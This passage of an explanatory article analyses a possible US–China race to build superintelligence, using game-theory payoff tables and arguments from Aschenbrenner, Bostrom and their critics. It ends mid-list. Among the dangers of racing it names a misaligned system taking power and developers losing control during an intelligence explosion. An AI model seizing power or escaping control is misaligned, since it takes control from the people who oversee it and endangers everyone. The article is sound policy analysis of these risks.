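# Arms races between national AI projects and how a leading system becomes obsolete

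## What an AI race between states is

An AI race between states is a contest in which governments, expecting their rivals to build advanced artificial intelligence, push their own developers to build it first. Writers on the subject usually describe the goal as either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field, or superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans in nearly all fields that matter economically or militarily.

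*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a strict definition, under which a state races if the main aim behind its AI decisions is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. Ordinary economic rivalry does not count, because a race needs a finishing line and GDP growth has none. The paper treats the finishing line as a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A country that comes second in an ordinary technology can buy it, copy it or catch up later, but it may never get that chance if its rival holds a decisive strategic advantage.

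By this standard it is unclear whether a race is under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that it was not, because governments put little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many developers gave strong models away. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) came to a similar view of China, which in public neither talks nor acts as if it means to reach superintelligence first. Two of the three also wrote the earlier paper, so the two judgments are not independent. American rhetoric is different, and they quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes its rival is racing may start to race too, even if the belief is false.

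### National AI projects

A national AI project is an effort to build advanced AI that a state runs, funds or regards as competing on its behalf. Fully state-run projects exist mainly as proposals. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

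The leading systems come from companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States and Moonshot AI in China, but officials on both sides speak of them in national terms. "We are leading China, and all others", Trump said of AI in September 2026. That same month China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find and exploit flaws in software, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Washington also restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, which fits the strict definition of racing. But it has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips there under certain conditions, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States does not race consistently.

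Part-ownership would fall between a company and a state programme. Trump said in June 2026 that he was open to it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that the leading companies give American sovereign funds five percent of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). These arrangements differ in how easily a government could change course. It can halt its own programme by order, but it can slow a company only through law, contracts, ownership or persuasion, and the company must also consider its domestic competitors.

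Discussions of an AI race between states usually focus on the United States and China because few others have the means to compete. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the first superintelligence project would need AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories on a scale that only a well-resourced state could command. It thinks the United States and its allies are uniquely placed to run such a project and that China may be able to compete. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the world has more than two powers, but defends a two-player model because computing power and talent are so concentrated. Such a model leaves out Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute.

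### Leads

The leading system is the most capable AI system at a given time. Its developer is the leader and the other developers are followers. One can measure a lead in time, as the number of months since the leader's system was as capable as the follower's is now, or in capability, as the difference between their systems on a given day.

These measures can move in opposite directions, as the economist Li Gan shows in a model of accelerating progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) scores capability from 0, a system that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, a system that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1. It spends about 15 of those months on the first half of the scale and only about 3 on the second, because better systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

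A follower six months behind when the leader stands at 0 trails by only about 0.06, because progress at that stage is slow. If the follower cuts its lag to three months by the time the leader reaches 1, it stands where the leader stood at month 15, at about 0.5. The lag has halved, but the difference in capability has grown more than eightfold. Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates for any country, but the effect requires only that progress accelerate. The difference in capability equals the lag multiplied by the leader's average speed over that stretch, so a lead of a few months means little when progress is slow and a great deal during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

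In December 2026 the strongest public models are American. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 points on 3 December and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337, a level that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between the two countries' best models could be larger or smaller than the public scores suggest.

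### Obsolescence

A system becomes obsolete when it loses its value because a better one exists. It is commercially obsolete when its users leave. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, shortly after its release. ABC News reported that by mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. A fall in the rankings doesn't by itself make a system obsolete, since users also care about price. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on the most capable models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative, which would mean that a leading system can lose its customers to a weaker one.

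A system becomes strategically obsolete when a rival's system makes it no longer useful to its state. A nuclear power, for example, deters attack because it can strike back. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could locate and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers needed to do so, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The warheads would then no longer deter an attack, even though they would be as powerful as before. An AI system could become obsolete in the same way. A program for breaking into a rival's networks is of little use once the rival's newer system has found and fixed the vulnerabilities it exploits.

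Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could gain a decisive advantage only through a sudden leap in capability, because military advantage is relative and a gradual improvement would give other states time to match it. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the leap would also have to defeat the rival's deterrent.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Much of the argument about AI races uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, their options and a payoff for each player in each outcome, with higher payoffs for outcomes the player prefers. Roussel and colleagues introduce the central idea, the Nash equilibrium, with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Once both are in the same shop, neither gains by leaving alone, whichever shop it is. A Nash equilibrium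 is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. A game can have more than one, and an equilibrium may not be good for the players.

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to set out how supporters of racing see the situation:

| Prisoner's dilemma | State B holds back | State B races |
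|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 4 |
| **State A races** | A: 4, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If State B holds back, State A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing, so it races. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it still races. The table is symmetrical, so B races too, and each state gets 2. This outcome is an equilibrium because a state that stopped alone would drop from 2 to 0. Mutual restraint would give each state 3, but it is not an equilibrium because either state could get 4 by racing. Trust would not change this, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

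Now lower one payoff, the reward for racing alone, from 4 to 2:

| Trust dilemma | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 2 |
| **State A races** | A: 2, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B races, A still prefers to race, which gets it 2 instead of 0. If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, which gets it 3 instead of 2. The game has two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which neither does. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race.

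Any reward for racing alone below 3 would have had this effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower their estimate of what a winner would gain, but only enough to bring that reward to exactly 3. Mutual restraint is then a weak equilibrium, because racing never does worse than holding back, and the slightest doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, to reflect the danger of a catastrophe. That makes a race worse for both states, but on its own it would leave the game a prisoner's dilemma.

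The trust a state needs to hold back depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. In the trust dilemma above, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2, so a state should hold back only if p is above two thirds. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and lone restraint 0. With their numbers, restraint is worth 10p and racing 1 + p, so p only has to be above one ninth. Both sets of payoffs are illustrative rather than measured.

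The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt rest on different assumptions about what a state wants. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by defining a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses while its rival advances then becomes less secure even if its own systems are unchanged, so racing is always the better choice. That formula leaves out disasters that would also harm the winner. Katzke and Futerman include them, arguing that a technology able to overwhelm a superpower's military would also endanger the state that built it, through a war to stop the project, loss of control over the system, or the power it would give a few people at home. According to Roussel and colleagues, the type of game depends largely on how the harm from a catastrophe compares with the value of winning safely. The same two states might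 face both games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety scenarios built on classic games, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt.

### Where the views part

Views on AI races differ mostly over what belongs in these tables. The reward for being the only state to race depends on whether its lead lasts or followers soon copy, steal or rediscover what it has. It also depends on what a state gains from superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that being one step ahead in capability might not be enough to dominate anyone, and that a state might need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15.

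The payoff when both sides race depends on whether rivalry makes them less cautious. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time and money away from safety research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to compete hard, has argued that a comfortable lead would let it use some of that lead to work on safety. The payoff for mutual restraint matters only if rivals can stop together, which requires each to find out in time if the other has secretly continued.

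## The case for racing to win

The best-known argument for racing is that superintelligence would give its first owner so much power that coming second would be worth almost nothing. Leopold Aschenbrenner made it at length in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that he published in June 2024. In outline it runs:

1. The first state to have superintelligence gains a decisive military and economic advantage.
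2. That advantage makes its rival's forces useless, including its nuclear weapons and its weaker AI systems.
3. The rival will build superintelligence whether or not the state holds back.
4. A state that holds back therefore hands the advantage to its rival.

The argument also depends on the rival's victory being much worse than one's own. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could hold power permanently, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel and AI systems could check every citizen for dissent. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", he writes of the Chinese Communist Party, but he thinks its record of repression makes it too dangerous to rely on its goodwill.

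### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The argument builds on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence* (2014). Whether any project could get one depends mostly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period he calls the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and none will be far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of moderate speed could produce either outcome. Bostrom looked at six weapons and space races of the twentieth century and found gaps between the superpowers of about one month to five years, which is longer than a fast takeoff would last.

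In Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making further progress. Let I be a system's capability and c the constant human effort, and suppose that progress gets easier in proportion to capability. While people do all the work, dI/dt = cI, and in Bostrom's illustration capability doubles every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, dI/dt = (c + I)I. Starting when the system contributes as much as the people do, capability doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18, about the time people alone would take to double it. Under this equation capability would become infinite at month 18, but Bostrom points out that physical limits would slow the process before then.

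Acceleration can turn a modest lead into a decisive one, for the same reason as in Gan's model. Bostrom imagines a year-long takeoff, with nine months of slow progress followed by three of very fast progress, and a leader who is six months ahead. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the follower is still three months from its own fast phase. The leader could use those months to disable the follower's project.

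A comment by the AI researcher Paul Christiano on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, shows how much depends on this acceleration. Christiano considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a ten-thousandfold increase would give it only a modest share of the world's output. He agreed that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional. A superpower starts with far more than a billion dollars, so it would need a smaller leap, but its rival would also be closer to its own size. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued from historical cases that even gradual progress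 could produce a winner.

Bostrom described what could happen and did not urge any state to race. He also doubted that people with such an advantage would always use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world with it, partly because doing so would have killed an appalling number of people. But he thought the temptation would be much greater for a state that could disarm everyone else without killing anybody.

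### How superiority would win a war

Aschenbrenner turned this possibility into a recommendation for the United States. He writes of a "decisive economic and military advantage", which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats as equivalent to Bostrom's term. He argues that a state behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but a state behind in superintelligence could not. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best human, and they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Once robots could do physical work as well, the economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and the leader could outproduce its rivals.

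Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but he estimates that the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

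Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner is among those who expect superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence too. He imagines better sensors that find submarines and launchers, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage warheads, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He also expects superhuman hacking to be able to shut down the armed forces of any state without superintelligence, presumably including any weaker AI they use. None of these weapons exists, so the claim that a better AI system would make a nuclear arsenal useless depends on forecasts about several technologies. He accepts that nobody knows the limits of science, but thinks a state with a billion superintelligent researchers would not need all of his examples to work.

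### Why the rival would not hold back

*Situational Awareness* argues that China could compete. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's best AI chip delivered perhaps a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. Aschenbrenner thought electricity would be a harder problem than chips, and that China had an advantage there because it had built about as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He expected American companies to keep a lead in algorithms equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thought their security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms or the trained models.

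Aschenbrenner doesn't believe that a treaty could keep both sides from building superintelligence. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each would still have thousands of warheads, and a cheat who secretly built a few more would gain little. An agreement to abolish nuclear weapons would be much less stable, since the first state to break it could threaten everyone else. He thinks an agreement on superintelligence would have the same weakness, because a secret programme that got a few months ahead might win outright. He believes the reward for racing alone is high enough to make the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

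### A long lead as a margin for safety

Supporters of racing may still think superintelligence is dangerous. Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to be extremely dangerous, and thinks the leader may have to pause for six months in the middle of it, or move much of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He argues that only a state with a comfortable lead can do this without being overtaken.

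A state that is two years ahead can pause for six months while its rival carries on and still lead by 18 months. If it were only two months ahead, the same pause would leave it four months behind. Aschenbrenner expects a state in that position to skip the pause and rush through the intelligence explosion, whatever the danger, for fear that its rival will get there first. He therefore thinks a large lead is safer than a close race.

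Any step that lengthens the lead, including guarding AI companies against theft, is therefore a safety measure. Speed alone is not, because if the rival copies or matches every advance, both sides reach dangerous systems sooner and neither gains any time. The plan also requires the leader to know roughly how far ahead it is and to give up part of its lead when the time comes, which may be hard for a government that has spent years warning about its rival.

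The present gap between public models, which Raschka measured at about three months, is much closer to the two months Aschenbrenner considers dangerous than to the two years he considers comfortable.

### The view in government

The American government has adopted the goal of winning, although its reasons are often less dramatic than Aschenbrenner's. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with a statement by Trump that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three parts as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In December, the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* again linked leadership in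 AI to American "dominance across many domains".

The plan argues for leadership on the grounds that the country with the largest AI ecosystem (chips, data centres, models and the businesses built around them) will set global standards and benefit economically and militarily. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the advisory firm American Global Strategies, develops this into a milder argument for racing. It calls the race "a marathon, not a sprint" and argues that the United States should win by inventing faster and getting more countries to use American technology. It opposes attempts to slow China down and suggests that export controls on general-purpose AI may no longer be useful, whereas Aschenbrenner praised the controls on chips.

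A contest over market share has no point at which one side wins for good. The milder argument is therefore a reason to invest in AI and perhaps to regulate it lightly, but a much weaker reason to think that a six-month pause would be a catastrophe.

Trump's remarks in September 2026 were closer to Aschenbrenner's position. A day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also said winning would help address the risks. He accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and did not suggest that the United States might use part of its lead to be more careful. Aschenbrenner's argument gives no reason to expect a leader to be safer than a follower unless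 the leader uses its lead in this way.

Later that month Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI, until the president's science adviser drafts another definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). An American document that promises leadership in "super intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary chatbots, and is not evidence of a programme to build the far more powerful systems Bostrom had in mind.

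On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal and a voluntary accord between him and the leaders of six American technology companies. Two days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). But the administration has not ruled out all contact with China. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) listed a dialogue with China among the administration's recent efforts to strengthen the American position.

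### What China says it wants

American accounts often attribute the same ambition to Beijing. American Global Strategies argues that the Communist Party sees winning in AI as part of China's national rejuvenation and as a way to replace the United States as the leading power.

China's published aims are broader and mostly economic. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on spreading the use of AI across the economy, with targets of more than 70 percent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI in July 2025. China does not announce a race to superintelligence in these documents, but a government racing in secret might publish much the same ones, so they cannot settle what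 China intends.

Some Chinese companies are more direct. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. The evidence that somebody in China will try to build such a system is therefore stronger than the evidence that the Chinese state will fully back the attempt.

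### Would declaring a race create one?

The argument for racing depends mostly on the claim that superiority would be decisive, which Bostrom and Aschenbrenner both defend at length. If being a year behind would only leave a state poorer and less well armed, it could hold back for a while and catch up later, whatever its rival did.

They offer much less evidence that the rival will go ahead regardless. Aschenbrenner writes about what China could do "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and admits that its government might be incompetent or stifle AI with regulation. He still recommends assuming an all-out Chinese effort, which is a sensible precaution but not evidence that China is making one. In the payoff tables, this assumption means setting p, the probability that the rival holds back, to zero, which makes racing the better choice in both games before anyone has estimated the payoffs.

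Assuming that China will race could also cause it to race. A Chinese leader who hears that the United States wants unchallenged dominance, and believes that superintelligence would provide it, has a strong reason to start. Aschenbrenner replies that China will notice anyway, once AI can do the work of software engineers and companies are building trillion-dollar computing clusters. He would rather the United States win first and negotiate afterwards. Once China clearly could not catch up, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

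Even if China would have joined the race eventually, a Chinese effort that began a year later would leave the United States with a longer lead, which by Aschenbrenner's own reasoning would make it safer. Announcing a race therefore works against even those who want to win it, because it gives China a reason to start sooner. The United States would also be offering a deal when China had least reason to trust it, since the United States would soon be too powerful for anyone to hold it to its word. Aschenbrenner expects rivals to be tempted to attack the leader's data centres before that happens.

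## The case that racing harms the state that races

The main argument against racing starts from the two beliefs that make a race look necessary. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They then argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should expect racing to endanger the state that races, even if that state wins.

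### War, loss of control and power at home

If the United States were building a system that would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, betting that the United States would accept the damage rather than start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly came into direct military conflict, though players in a game risk much less than governments do.

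They consider three ways in which the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but the electricity use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably give away a project of that size. Or China might hold off because it thought it could still win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

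Better security would not solve the problem. If China can steal the research, the American project speeds up China's and helps it keep pace. If security prevents the theft, China's main remaining option is an attack. Moving the work to a few guarded sites would make it harder to steal but easier to destroy.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over an apparently harmless activity. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Leaders who thought superintelligence was science fiction would also have no reason to race for it.

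Even if nobody attacks, the winner has to control what it has built. A system that could defeat the world's strongest armed forces could also defeat those of the state that owns it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is in general, but they think it is more likely if winning the race really does bring a decisive advantage. Such an advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, and methods that controlled one version might fail on a much more capable one that soon follows.

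If the system does obey, it gives the few people who control it the same superiority over their own country that the country has over its rivals. That would make a coup much easier. An American project that developed superintelligence quickly and in secret might therefore lead to the same kind of permanent dictatorship in the United States that Aschenbrenner fears from a Chinese victory.

### A smaller prize

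These dangers all shrink if superintelligence is less valuable. China has little reason to risk a war over a system that would only make the United States richer and somewhat better armed. A weaker system would also do less harm if it escaped control. However, Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that an AI system could destabilise civilisation without being reliable enough to give either side a victory.

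There is also less reason to race if a state can't turn its lead into political gains or won't use it. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. It also didn't attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, when it had a temporary military lead. If it would not use a temporary lead in AI either, a race might leave it and its rival in a more dangerous standoff than before, with neither able to dominate the other.

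Rendall and colleagues describe how an AI race could raise the risk of war even if winning it gave no decisive advantage. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to compare AI systems, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. A cyberattack could also have disabled one side's forces without its knowledge. Faster weapons would leave less time for decisions, and a nuclear power that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch, much as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was meant to automate retaliation.

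The argument against racing is therefore strongest if the prize is decisive, and weaker if the prize is large but not decisive. A lead that gave the United States ten years of military superiority but left China's deterrent intact might be worth a lot to the United States without giving China enough reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't show that pursuing such a lead would be a mistake. They distinguish a race to superintelligence from the broader aim of staying ahead in technology, which they think a country can pursue without such a race.

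### What solving alignment would leave unsolved

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a longer list of dangers. They count five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- A misaligned system takes power.
- People use an obedient system to take power.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid change causes one disruption after another until society cannot recover.
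- Competition leads people to hand decisions over to AI little by little, until they no longer have control.

Solving alignment would remove only the first danger. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however good the technology is. A state could win the race with a perfectly obedient system and still face a war or a coup.

Racing could make alignment harder by giving safety researchers less time with each system before they have to deal with a more dangerous one. Some supporters of speed argue that slowing down would delay safety work too, because researchers need advanced systems to study and those systems will eventually do much of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each system, or to use its help, before its successor arrives.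 Their argument assumes that racing does not also bring more people and computing power into safety research. They expect it to do the opposite, because competition draws both towards making systems more capable.

Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as systems stay below the capability level their developers can handle. Tests can show a developer that its systems are about to exceed that level, but this helps little if competition prevents the developer from stopping.

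They also doubt that the winner would get what it raced for. On a common five-level scale of computer security, the top level keeps out even the most determined and well-resourced states. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three, so a rival could probably steal the leading system. An intelligence explosion might produce a lead too large for theft to close, but a developer would also be most likely to lose control during one, and then no state would have the advantage.

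### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn these arguments into four payoff tables, beginning with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing. The game is symmetrical, so one state's payoffs are enough:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
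| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After lowering the value of winning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact values. Mutual restraint is clearly better than racing alone only in the last row, which makes the game in that row a trust dilemma.

The classification therefore depends on the claim that states gain something more by holding back together, such as time to solve safety problems and a lower risk of war. It also depends on which payoffs in the table are reduced by the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the dangers only when both states race, but a state that races alone could also lose control of its system. Subtracting that risk from the payoff for racing alone would make the game a trust dilemma even without any bonus for cooperation.

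Katzke and Futerman reach the same classification because they think the dangers would make each state prefer that nobody built superintelligence, even if that state could be the only one to build it. Their argument assumes only that a government wants its own state to survive, not that it puts humanity before its own country. The physicist Arthur Compton did put humanity first when he considered the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, and thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance.

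*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, calculates how large the risk must be for a state to lose on average by building superintelligence alone. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the harm from a catastrophe and r the probability that building superintelligence causes one. If nobody builds it, each side gets 0. A state that builds it alone gets (1 − r)W − rD on average, which is below 0 when r is greater than W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the risk passes 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

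The harm from losing to the rival does not appear in this formula, because the rival does not win if both states hold back or if the state deciding races alone. Aschenbrenner's fear of a Chinese victory therefore cannot turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it raises the amount of trust a state needs to hold back. In the essay's model, with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and D nine times W, a state should hold back when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will too, if losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 62 percent sure.

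*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Countries in the model tend to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. This is close to what the critics of racing argue, despite what the paper's title suggests, so much of the disagreement is about the size of the risk. The RAND model also differs from the critics' argument in the choices it allows. One country is certain to develop AGI, so the two can agree to be careful but can't agree that nobody will build it.

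### How racing provokes racing

In a trust dilemma, anything that makes a state doubt its rival's restraint is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing creates such doubt in two ways. It gives the rival reason to fear that the racing state will gain a decisive advantage, and it suggests that an agreement to hold back would fail. They are more confident that racing changes how the rival sees its incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves.

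Mateusz's example is the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which led the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. The comparison is imperfect because Soviet leaders had seen the weapon work, whereas China would be reacting to a programme whose product did not yet exist. A closer parallel might be the space race, in which each side kept trying to outdo the other's latest achievement.

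The claim that racing would provoke China matters most if China is not already racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are pursuing superintelligence while China's strategy puts long-term development first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain from rivalry exaggerated a foreign threat.

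These sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for their view of China. The companies may also be right about Beijing, even though they have an interest in talking about a race.

### If the rival races anyway

The best reply to this argument is that a state cannot avoid the dangers of a race by staying out of it. If China builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, Americans suffer whether or not the United States was racing. By racing, the United States might add only a little to that risk while greatly reducing the chance of Chinese domination.

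Katzke and Futerman accept that this reasoning can be sound. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate. A government that thinks these outcomes equally bad will build. An agreement that cut the Chinese risk to 5 percent would reverse the choice, even if the technology were no safer. So would an additional risk of more than 10 percentage points that the American project would lead to a war or a coup.

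The reply also works better for some dangers than for others, because a state that stays out of the race avoids some of the harm even if its rival carries on. An uncontrolled superintelligence threatens everyone wherever it is built. But China has no reason to bomb American AI projects if there are none, and a Chinese system is harder to use to seize power in Washington than an American one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. The payoffs in their final table favor racing in that case, since the state would get 1 instead of 0. But they add that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, which could make holding back the better choice even then. Roussel and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a formal model when the harm from losing control is great enough.

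Their main answer is that no state can ever be certain its rival will race. The rival's decision depends partly on what the other state does, and a government that wants to prevent a race can offer an agreement with inspections or, more dangerously, threaten to sabotage the rival's project. This is a reply to people who think China will inevitably race, but it is less useful to a government with good evidence that a race has begun and that talks have failed.

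Even that government could make the race less dangerous. Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share what they learn about keeping AI under control, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States could likewise share alignment research without first trusting China to hold back. Choosing what to share would be difficult, since a method that makes a system more obedient may also make it more useful to a rival's army.

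## The case that no lead is final

Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree about what a country would have to give up to win the race, but another group of writers doubts that anyone can win it. They expect competitors to match any leading system soon, and they think power will go to the state that uses AI throughout its economy and army.

This view combines three claims:

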